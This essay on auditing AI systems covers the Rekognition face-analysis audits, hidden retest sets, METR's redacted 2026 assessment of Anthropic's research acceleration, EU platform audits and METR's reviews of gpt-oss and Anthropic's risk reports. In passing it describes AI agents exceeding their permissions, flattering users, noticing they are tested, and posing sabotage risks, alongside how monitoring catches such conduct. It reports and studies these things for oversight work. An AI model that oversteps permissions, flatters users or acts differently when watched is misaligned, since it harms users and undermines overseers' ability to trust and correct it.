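Wood wrote that Amazon had offered to work with the researchers and received no answer. A joint test of the November version on both sets of photographs would have settled most of this argument, but unfortunately there wasn't one. VentureBeat's *Prominent AI researchers call on Amazon to stop selling Rekognition facial analysis* reported that a group of AI researchers then published a letter disputing Amazon's arguments and asking it to stop selling Rekognition to police. They warned that people tend to trust automated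 results too much, which weakens Amazon's assurance that an officer always makes the decision.

In June 2020, during nationwide protests about racism and policing, Amazon suspended police use of its face recognition for a year. In May 2021 it extended the suspension until further notice. IBM left the face-recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police until a federal law regulated it. Campaigners and Amazon shareholders had cited the first audit when they asked for restrictions, so the audit probably contributed to Amazon's suspension. But the suspension came 17 months after the retest results and within weeks of the first protests, so the protests are the more likely trigger. The suspension stopped police from using the matching feature, but it didn't repair the feature the auditors had tested, which was a different one.

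### Repairs that stop where the test stops

A narrow audit can get the worst problem fixed quickly, but Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020) warned in *Saving Face* that after audits like their own, a company may improve its product only for the groups and the task that the auditors measured. For instance, it might improve gender classification but not age estimation.

A company may fix only the audited task in good faith. A manager who reads that the product fails at guessing gender will tell the engineers to fix that, and they will collect photographs labelled by gender. But customers may take the good retest as evidence about the whole product, and then the audit has made them more confident in features that nobody checked. A retest report should therefore name the task every time it mentions an improvement, with wording such as "gender classification improved" rather than "the bias is fixed".

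Raji and colleagues also argue that an audit can harm the people it is meant to protect. To get reliable results for a small group, an auditor has to collect many pictures of its members, who then give up more privacy as a group than others. Darker-skinned women were 4.4% of one of the older test sets and 21.3% of the new one. Publishing the pictures lets others check the work, but also lets companies add them to training sets, possibly for surveillance products that the people pictured would oppose.

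Buolamwini (2019), in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, told the US Congress that the audit's designers chose parliamentarians because they are public figures whose governments had already posted their photographs under permissive licences. That is much better than NIST's collection, which according to the testimony includes mugshots, visa photographs and images of exploited children, all obtained without consent. It still falls short of consent, because a member of parliament in Dakar who posed for an official portrait had not agreed to help improve face-analysis software.

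Fixing a system after an audit can do more harm than the audit itself. After the first audit, IBM assembled a collection of a million faces to make its systems work better on a wider range of people. The faces came from Flickr photographs that their owners had licensed for reuse, but the people pictured had no chance to refuse. An audit that recommends "more diverse training data" without saying how to get it makes such shortcuts more likely. Even a fix made without them can leave people worse off if the product is mainly used to watch them. Buolamwini told Congress that face-based tools are open to abuse however accurate they are, and asked for a moratorium on police use rather than better software.

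### What a second, unpublished test would add

Once a test of a frontier model is published, its questions and answers can end up in the training data without anyone intending it, because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text from the internet. Ojewale and colleagues list uncompromised data among the things auditors struggle to obtain. The face analysis audits had a milder form of this problem. Raji and Buolamwini hadn't shared their photographs with any company before the retest, but the first paper contained enough detail for others to rebuild the set, as IBM did. They accept that the companies might have tuned their products to these particular faces, and suggest testing the products on a new set of similar people as a check.

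An auditor can plan for this from the start. Suppose the auditor writes 4,000 tasks that tempt an AI agent to exceed its permissions, and randomly splits them into two sets of 2,000. In the first audit, the model oversteps in 15% of the tasks in each set. The auditor publishes one set and keeps the other private. Six months later, the developer announces a fix, and the model oversteps in 2% of the published tasks and 12% of the unpublished ones. An auditor who retested only the published tasks would conclude that the developer had removed nearly all of the problem, when it had removed about a fifth.

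Running both sets the first time matters because, if the auditor wrote new tasks only for the retest, the developer could object that they were harder than the old ones, and nobody could prove otherwise. The size of the sets matters too. With 200 tasks in each, a fall from 15% to 12% would mean 24 failures instead of 30, and chance alone would produce a difference that large more than a third of the time.

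However, an unpublished set stops being secret once the auditor runs it through the developer's systems, because the tasks appear in the developer's logs. The contract can forbid the developer to train on them, but the auditor can't easily check whether it has. It's safer to prepare several batches, use each for one before-and-after comparison, and then publish it so that outsiders can check the marking. If the auditor deposits a hash of every batch at the start, the developer can also confirm that nobody rewrote the tasks after seeing how the model performed.

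Secrecy also doesn't prevent a repair that covers only the kind of task in the test. A developer that reads a description of the test can use an AI system to generate thousands of similar tasks and train the model on them. The model might then improve at tasks of that kind, and so do well on the unpublished set, but still misbehave in slightly different ones. The auditor therefore needs a third set from a neighbouring area. If the original tasks involved agents writing code, the third set could involve agents handling email or buying supplies. A model that improves on the first two sets but not the third has had the kind of narrow repair that Raji and colleagues warned about.

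Auditors need to adjust the notice they give before publication for the same reason. Buolamwini and Gebru gave the companies their results and method but not the photographs, and a similar level of disclosure is about right for a frontier developer. The developer needs a description of the fault and a few examples to start work, but not the whole test. If the fault could hurt people immediately, the auditor may have to hand over more and accept that those tasks can no longer be used for testing.

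Tests of frontier models can also expose people. An auditor looking for another problem like GPT-4o's flattery might build a test from the conversations of users in distress. If the auditor published them, those conversations could enter the training data of every large developer, and a later model might repeat parts of them to strangers. The auditor could instead publish invented conversations that follow the same pattern, which would be less realistic but would not expose anyone. The real ones could be kept for the unpublished set if the users agree.

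## Reporting under redaction: METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026

Buolamwini and Gebru could publish every error rate they measured because anyone could buy the products they tested. An auditor working inside a company sees far more, but the company can usually keep some of it out of the report. In autumn 2026, METR, the nonprofit evaluator that had assessed four AI companies earlier that year, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If a company's models help build their successors, dangerous models may arrive sooner than the company or any regulator has planned for. METR published its conclusions on 5 November, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

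### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which it used mostly to analyse data.

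Anthropic also showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) considers the date each model became available to most employees one of the most useful facts in the assessment. Outsiders who rely on public launches learn of each advance late, and may never learn of a model the company doesn't release.

METR got more access than it expected, although Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so its analysis depends on Anthropic having recorded their scores correctly. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed the change, and had not yet reached any conclusion on that question when the check was dropped. Readers had less protection in METR's early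 2026 pilot, which a company could have left without public notice.

METR also disclosed that the team member who had discussed a job with Anthropic received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

### About twice as fast, with a wide range

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR wrote that it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace.

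The main measurement behind this uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025, and its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date. The 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choices METR made in the analysis, such as which models to include.

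The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices. It depends heavily on an assumption about how hard the tasks are. Suppose one model solves 60 of 100 tasks, its successor solves 80, and the next solves 90. The gain has halved from 20 tasks to 10, but if those 10 are far harder than the 20 before them, progress may have sped up. METR found that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so it can't tell from the data which assumption is right.

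METR also got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included models from all developers, and offered two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the later rise isn't real progress. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would be a reason to give the 1.4 less weight. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison. Its models now solve most tasks in some benchmarks, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

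METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model sped up their own work about twelvefold. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the estimate is right, the effect on the company's progress could be much smaller. Suppose an experiment takes two days to set up and eight days to run. Setting it up 12 times faster reduces the total from ten days to about 8.2, which makes the whole experiment only about 1.2 times as fast.

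### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR reported this reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal.

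Under the approach to risk assessment it had set out on 14 October, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress (improvement that comes from better methods rather than more computing power), and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some items were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

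The redactions affect some of METR's conclusions more than others.

| METR's conclusion | What a reader can examine | What a reader has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scores have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | The interval, the results under other assumptions, and METR's doubts | Anthropic's records of its unreleased models |
| Models are improving about twice as fast overall | The benchmark estimate | Intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress |
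| AI caused about 80% of the acceleration | Some remarks from interviews and the staff polls | How METR weighed the competing explanations |
| METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration | The conclusion itself | Details of bottlenecks and forecasts |

The estimate of a twofold speed-up is the best supported. It is close to the benchmark result, and METR's informal range of 1.3 to 3 is close to the benchmark interval, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have changed the estimate much. That evidence may have mattered more in METR's decision not to settle on 1.4. The 80% figure depends more on evidence readers can't see.

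The conclusion about bottlenecks is probably the hardest to check, because an outsider who doubts it can't look at the bottlenecks METR considered and argue that it underestimated one. Some readers consider the conclusion very important. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists it among METR's central findings and writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, less than a year away.

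Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this project, had described the problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra accepts that outside scientists will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should be able to read the evidence and form their own views on difficult scientific questions instead of trusting the evaluators' judgment. The Anthropic assessment falls well short of this. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both significantly uncertain about it. Outside review is most needed when evidence is this ambiguous. Even the people on METR's team who had access to it disagreed.

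It isn't clear which way Anthropic would have wanted the redactions to skew the report. A high figure might alarm regulators but impress investors, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions, so Anthropic couldn't change the figure. But METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions, so it may have objected less often than it should have.

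### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access to private documents mattered most for one sentence in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, about a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

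According to the public version of the risk report, AI had sped up Anthropic's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated this on 14 August, reporting that the company didn't yet believe its work was moving twice as fast.

The private version was less reassuring, because it put Anthropic's central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

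The public sentence correctly reported which side of two the estimate fell on, but a reader could just as easily have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5. Suppose a lorry approaches a bridge with a limit of 40 tonnes, and a scale that can be wrong by two tonnes either way reads 39.4. "Under 40 tonnes" is an accurate account of the reading, but a guard who hears only that may wave the lorry across. The guard needs the reading and the possible error. (1.97 is as close to 2 as 39.4 is to 40.)

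Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high counts in its favour, but perhaps not by much. If Anthropic thought there was a 65% chance that the true figure was lower, there was still a 35% chance that it was higher. Because the estimate was so close to two, the chance of being over the threshold would have been only slightly less than 35%, which is high for a threshold meant to give early warning.

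The exact figure also affects how soon a company should expect to cross the line. If the speed-up had grown steadily from 1.5 to 1.97 over six months, it would reach two in about 12 days. At the same pace, a company still at 1.5 would take more than six months. "Not yet by a factor of 2" describes both cases. Confidentiality is a weak defence of that wording, since competitors would have learned nothing about how to go faster from the words "just below two".

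A better defence is that the public sentence and the threshold make different comparisons. As Benzinga relayed it, the sentence compared Anthropic's research with the same research done without AI. METR compared the company's progress with the company's own past progress. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. Going from 1.2 to 2 is a speed-up of about 1.7 times. Anthropic could therefore have been right that AI had not doubled the speed of its research, even if its overall progress had doubled.

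The threshold also uses a different baseline from METR's. METR compares the current rate of progress with the average rate between March 2024 and October 2025, while the threshold compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much. If AECI scores rose by 10 points a year on METR's baseline and 12 on the threshold's, a current rate of 19 would be 1.9 times the first but about 1.6 times the second. A company that reports on a threshold should therefore use the threshold's exact comparison and give its best estimate, with a range.

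In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic then moved towards METR's position. Early that month it had stated in its S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the US public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended S-1 on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed from current models.

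That is a legitimate way to meet a threshold that covers both observed and expected progress, but it doesn't address METR's point about the July models. It also raises a question about August, when the policy already covered expected progress but the public sentence described only the present. Cotra, who had seen only the public assessment, judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

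Nearly three months passed between the press reports in August and the amended filing. If progress had doubled in speed, the company advanced as far in that time as it used to in nearly six months. A clearer sentence in August would have given regulators and the public most of those three months to react.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of an earlier version of the same argument. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but wrote that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" when summarising a survey of its staff. METR also objected that the argument overlooked large accelerations short of full automation, which METR went on to study that autumn. A reader told only that METR agreed with the conclusion would have missed these objections, so an auditor should report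 separately on whether a claim is true and whether the company has shown it to be true.

### Who can stop or edit a report

The terms for publishing such reports changed quickly during October and November 2026.

| Arrangement | The company's power over publication | The company's power to redact |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment section, 20 October | Could veto the whole review | Any part of it |
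| METR's acceleration assessment, 5 November | No control over the conclusions | Any non-public information |
| Anthropic's terms for embedded METR staff, announced 15 October | No veto | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's terms for four embedded assessors, announced in November | Can request a delay | Confidential information |

The veto applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report and which the reviewers called relatively lightweight. Anthropic redacted nothing. The reviewers made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but didn't change any conclusions, and they expected the terms of future reviews to differ.

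Anthropic left intact the review it could have blocked, but removed most of the best evidence from the assessment whose conclusions it couldn't control. This is probably because an investigation of a company's training methods contains many more secrets than a review of its written argument. Still, knowing whether a company could veto a report isn't enough to judge how open the report is.

Readers cannot tell from published reviews whether a company has vetoed others. Suppose a company commissions ten reviews, vetoes the three most critical, and redacts nothing from the rest. The reviewers could truthfully state in all seven published reviews that the company made no redactions. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, but outsiders cannot check. A register that lists each assessment when it begins would let readers ask what happened to any that were never published.

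A report with "no redactions" can also give readers little evidence if it leaves the underlying material out. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the February report. But the report's argument relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that the public couldn't see, and METR didn't review whether leaving them out was appropriate. METR (2026) had done more in a March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by its models, reading the unredacted text and including a synopsis of the redactions in the public version.

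OpenAI's November agreements cover METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, according to OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments". The company's right to request a delay could matter more than it seems. Publication may need to wait a few weeks while engineers fix a security flaw. But when models change every couple of months, a report that comes out three months late describes systems that the company has partly replaced. An assessor can presumably refuse a delay, though one that hopes to return next year has a reason to agree. A maximum delay written into the contract would remove most of that pressure.

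### The case for redaction

Anthropic's main argument for redaction is that it lets assessors see more. Anthropic writes that some information relevant to its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives assessors deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. If it had to publish whatever an assessor saw, it would probably show assessors less. METR might then have published all of its evidence but had none about unreleased models.

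The argument is stronger than usual for this assessment because the evidence concerns how to do AI research faster. Someone who worries that AI is advancing too quickly should not want METR to publish a list of the methods that worked. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged on X that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

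This reason fits some of the redacted items better than others. A description of a new training method would directly help a competitor. A competitor who read an estimate that methods are improving 1.6 times as fast as before (an invented figure) would learn that faster progress is possible, but not how to achieve it. Internal forecasts probably reveal more about a company's business plans than about its methods.

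Redactions also nearly always have both a safety reason and a commercial one, because anything that helps a competitor go faster reduces Anthropic's lead. A company can sincerely believe it is removing a passage for safety and still remove too much, which is the best argument for letting someone else decide the doubtful cases.

Cotra's case for openness runs into the same difficulty. Cotra writes that publishing evidence helps companies learn from each other, since it is hard for them to share details privately with competitors. This works well for monitoring and other safety methods, but a company could also learn how to speed up its research this way. The other two benefits Cotra gives don't depend on competitors. Outside scientists can take part in setting safety standards, and they can tell which evaluators do good work. Cotra also accepts limits on openness. In its report on how OpenAI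 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, METR published an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

### Who should see which version

On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full text of METR's report and the basis for the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused to supply the full text. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. White accepted that the redactions made it hard for others to verify METR's work, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess."

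Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter with the same title. He recognised the case for withholding sensitive material from publication but argued that this didn't rule out giving it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

Byrne's distinction is a good one, because Anthropic's stated reasons concern competitors and a parliamentary committee doesn't train models. Anthropic could still object that every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, and that most MPs couldn't judge the technical evidence without help. Both problems would be smaller if the UK AI Security Institute, which already works with Anthropic on safety, read the full report and told the committee whether it supported METR's conclusions.

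Brundage and colleagues' proposal for separate versions, with the full text for boards and sometimes regulators, could be extended to other readers.

| Reader | Version | What the reader does with it |
|---|---|---|
| The company's board | Full report, including disagreements among the auditors | Orders changes and questions managers |
| A regulator or legislative committee | Full report, in confidence | Compares companies and considers new rules |
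| A second auditor | Full report and audit record | Checks the interpretation as well as the figures |
| Customers, investors and the public | Redacted report, with a description of each important gap | Decides how far to rely on the conclusion |

The conclusion should be the same in every version of the report. If the board reads "just below two, and plausibly above" while the public reads "not yet two", the company has changed the conclusion rather than redacted it. An auditor can guard against this by writing the conclusion first, without confidential information, and requiring the company to use that wording whenever it cites the audit.

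METR's assessment is a good model for much of the rest. An audit report should give the dates of the work, the auditors' conflicts of interest, who paid, and any access the company refused or withdrew. Each estimate should have a range that includes the effect of other reasonable methods, since METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is more informative than its confidence interval alone. The report should also give any disagreement among the auditors, the changes they made at the company's request, and the date or event after which readers should stop relying on it.

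Notes on redactions need more than the word "redacted". For a hypothetical developer, a useful one might read:

> The developer removed a monthly measure of how efficiently it trains its models. This measure supports our estimate that progress is twice as fast as before. Without it, we would have estimated 1.7 times as fast, with a range from 1.2 to 2.6. Two of our five assessors thought we gave the measure too much weight. We offered to publish only its change over the past year, but the developer refused.

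A customer who read this would learn what kind of evidence was missing, which conclusion it supported and how much it mattered, without competitors learning anything about the developer's methods.

### Settling disputes over redactions

METR could criticise Anthropic's redactions but couldn't appeal against them. The arbitration that Brundage and colleagues propose for other disputes could work for redactions too. The company would mark each passage it wanted removed and give a specific reason, such as "describes a training method that competitors don't have". The auditor would accept the reason or propose a less revealing version. If they couldn't agree, an arbitrator with permission to read the full text would decide within, say, ten days. The auditor would publish everything else in the meantime, so that the company couldn't delay the whole report by contesting one paragraph.

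Redactions should also expire. The evaluators' open letter of September 2026 asked for time limits, and METR's finding strengthens the case for them. If progress has doubled in speed, a year-old method is as outdated as a two-year-old one used to be. The arbitrator could set an expiry date for each redaction, after which the auditor would restore the passage unless the company showed it was still sensitive.

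For evidence that has to stay secret longer, the company could commission attested summaries, in which an outside expert reads the complete evidence and signs a statement on whether the public version is a fair account of it. Ideally, several experts would make their own estimates before seeing the auditor's, and all the estimates would be published, which wouldn't reveal any training methods. If three experts put Anthropic's speed-up at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.2, readers could be fairly confident that METR's conclusion didn't depend on its own reading of ambiguous evidence, whereas estimates of 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1 would show that the evidence was too ambiguous to support a single number.

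The company shouldn't choose these experts, for the same reasons that it shouldn't choose its auditor. The company's board isn't a substitute for them either. Its members can read everything, but they share the company's interest in keeping its lead, so their approval of a redaction gives outsiders little added assurance. A regulator would be better placed, especially if it received full reports from several developers and could notice when one had hidden something the others were willing to publish.

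## Tracking remediation: EU platform audits and the review of OpenAI's open-weight models

After an auditor publishes a finding, somebody has to check whether the company fixes the problem. The company may have promised a fix, made a change, or made a change that a test has shown to work, and its announcements often leave unclear which of these has happened. "We are expanding our monitoring" could describe a plan, newly installed software, or software that has already caught a violation the auditor planted. The EU has detailed rules on what online platforms must do after a bad audit. For frontier models, the nearest equivalents are METR's reviews of OpenAI's tests on its open-weight models and of Anthropic's risk reports.

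### A month to answer the auditor

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines that have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. Each must pay for an independent audit every year, as Google (2025) explains in the public version of its audit response.

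Under Article 37, the auditor's opinion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. In the last two cases, the auditor must recommend specific measures, and the company must adopt an "audit implementation report" within one month, setting out what it will do. The company may refuse a recommendation, but it must explain why and describe any alternative measures. Under Article 42, it must publish both the audit report and the implementation report within three months of receiving the audit. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces the rule that lets companies leave confidential information out of the published versions. Delegated Regulation 2024/436, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, adds templates for both reports. Neither New York City's hiring law nor the White House Accord requires a company to publicly explain why it refused a recommendation.

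A platform can write a plan in a month but can seldom rebuild a moderation system, so its implementation report will contain mostly promises. These are not independently checked until the next yearly audit. The auditor of X (formerly Twitter) finished X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) in late August 2024, and platforms had until 28 November to publish. A second audit on the same timetable would become public in November 2025, 15 months after the first auditor reported its findings. That delay may be tolerable for a complaints form, but a frontier developer can replace its best model several times in that period.

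The law requires very large platforms to assess the risks they pose to society, such as the spread of disinformation. In its 2024 audit of X, FTI Consulting wrote that it had seen no evidence of robust and effective assessments. If X responded by writing a longer assessment, that alone wouldn't show that it had fixed the problem. The next auditor would have to check whether the new assessment identified risks that outside researchers had already documented, and whether X had acted on them.

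The same firm may audit a platform for up to ten years in a row. This helps with follow-up because the firm knows what it recommended, but it may also make the firm reluctant to admit that its earlier advice didn't work.

### Eighteen negative opinions out of nineteen

In the first year, 18 of the 19 audited services received adverse or qualified opinions, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. A negative conclusion on just one obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A platform that broke 30 obligations one year and fixed 29 of them by the next would therefore get the same overall opinion in both years. Anyone tracking repairs needs the conclusion on each obligation.

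For *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, Holznagel (2025) read most of the first reports and found that few revealed much substantive non-compliance. Large accounting firms had audited most of the platforms, and Holznagel thinks the way they worked explains much of the shortage of findings.

The auditors' most damaging choice was to skip obligations that the Commission was already investigating. EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG gave none on six for TikTok. EY's reason was that the investigation might turn up contrary evidence. Financial auditors do withhold an opinion when they can't get enough evidence, but EY also reported that Facebook had cooperated fully and imposed no limits. FTI Consulting was able to audit X's risk assessments while the Commission was investigating the same obligations. A provision without a conclusion gets no recommendation, so the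 company has nothing to answer in its implementation report about the obligations under most suspicion.

EY also took its criteria from the text of the law and, where they existed, from Facebook's own definitions. For example, Facebook defines "timely" handling of complaints about its moderation decisions as 72 hours. A platform that misses that limit in a fifth of cases could hire more reviewers, or it could redefine "timely" as 96 hours and pass the next audit without handling complaints any faster. A follow-up should use the original criterion, and if the company has changed it, the auditor should report results under both versions.

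Holznagel found little sign of extensive testing either. For one obligation, EY inspected a user's report of illegal content and confirmed that Facebook had sent a receipt. EY, KPMG and Deloitte declined to give any assurance about the design or operation of the platforms' algorithms, although EY compared YouTube's code and documentation with YouTube's public description of how it recommends videos. Holznagel takes most examples from EY's audits of Facebook and YouTube, and concedes that X may have had more findings partly because it complied less. The criticism of skipped provisions doesn't depend on the comparison with X, because EY itself listed the provisions it skipped.

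The second round covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits TikTok, so it is not a neutral observer. None of the 23 services was a stand-alone chatbot. The audit duty can apply to a chatbot if the Commission designates its search function as a very large search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function in 2025, well over the threshold, but the duty begins only after designation. The audit of a designated platform should already cover a chatbot built into it, such as Grok in X, through the platform's risk assessment.

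### Seventeen recommendations on gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models with open weights, so anyone can download the files and run or retrain them. As OpenAI acknowledges in the model card, it can't recall copies that attackers already have or add safeguards to them. Any recommendation about the release therefore had to take effect beforehand.

OpenAI tried to measure the worst case by retraining gpt-oss-120b, the larger model, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then checked whether the result reached the "High" danger threshold in its safety policy. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), the retrained models scored about the same as the best existing open-weight models on biology benchmarks, or marginally higher. This result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original models.

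METR (2025) was one of several outside reviewers of the method. It saw an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on an older model, o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent.

| Type of recommendation | Made | Implemented, by METR's count | Urgent ones implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's full ability | 7 | 5 | 4 of 4 |
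| Additional tests | 6 | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 | None made |
| Other information | 3 | 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Total | 17 | 8 | 5 of 6 |

OpenAI counts nine recommendations adopted and eight declined. The extra one may be the sixth urgent recommendation, which METR considers only partly addressed. OpenAI gave METR reasons for declining the rest, and its model card also covers which recommendations it adopted and why. METR doesn't repeat or assess the reasons in its summary, so readers can't tell from it whether METR found them convincing.

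OpenAI adopted most of the recommendations METR thought urgent and, by METR's count, only three of the other 11. Those priorities seem sensible, but the rules of the review made a high adoption rate easier to reach. Reviewers could recommend only what OpenAI could do within 14 business days with data it could obtain, so an experiment that needed two months could not count as a rejected recommendation. Advice against releasing the model could not count either, because METR didn't evaluate that decision.

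Some of the repairs were substantial, including those that followed an urgent recommendation about ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model had beaten experts on three biology tests but not on ProtocolQA, the fourth, so a small change in that score could determine whether a model counted as dangerous. METR asked for extra checks. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had overestimated performance and reran it on all the models. It also added laboratory procedures with deliberate errors to the training data, which gave the retrained model a better chance of showing what it could do.

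METR confirmed such changes mainly by reading the published paper. It didn't retrain the model, so it could verify that OpenAI had reported a new experiment but not that the experiment was sound. Its count of implemented recommendations is also generous in places. METR had asked for graphs of how performance in biology and cybersecurity improves when the model uses more computing power to answer, and it recorded this recommendation as implemented although OpenAI published the graphs for only one test.

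The recommendation that METR counted as partly addressed was to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI first replied that it used a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't share them, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. This was arguably the most important of the six. The other urgent fixes clarified the measurement or its assumptions, but without knowing the threshold, no outsider could tell how close the result was to it.

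METR's draft described OpenAI's follow-up on this recommendation partly by comparing the early version of the paper with the published one. OpenAI asked METR to remove the comparison because OpenAI treats unpublished drafts as confidential. The removal didn't change METR's conclusions, but readers need a before-and-after comparison to judge a fix. A review contract should let the reviewer describe how the company responded to each recommendation, even if the company's draft stays private.

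### Did METR return to its advice to Anthropic?

METR lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026. Anthropic fixed many problems in the reports before publication. In the first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR found six significant and 17 minor issues in an earlier version of the report, and three significant and nine minor issues in the final version. In the second, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR removed two significant and six minor issues because of Anthropic's revisions.

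Most of these were repairs to an argument. Rewriting a sentence that claimed too much makes Anthropic's report more accurate but doesn't change the model or the company's monitoring. One repair in 2025 involved more than rewording. Anthropic had told METR that its training put negligible pressure on the reasoning its models write out. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and corrected parts of the report.

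The first three reviews contain 21 recommendations. Neither the March nor the May review reports what happened to each earlier recommendation, but several subjects recur.

| Subject | October 2025 | March 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models noticing that they are in a test | Significant issue; METR suggests tests of what models know about their situation | Significant issue again; METR asks for an investigation | Anthropic's August report lists it as a limitation |
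| Upper limit on what models can do | METR asks for harder tests | Major objection: the main evidence is a survey of 16 staff | In May, METR finds the survey inadequate and asks for other indicators |
| Monitoring of AI use inside Anthropic | METR suggests checking monitors against known incidents | METR asks Anthropic to extend monitoring of its coding tool from 10% towards 100% | Anthropic's August report covers evaluations of its automated monitoring |

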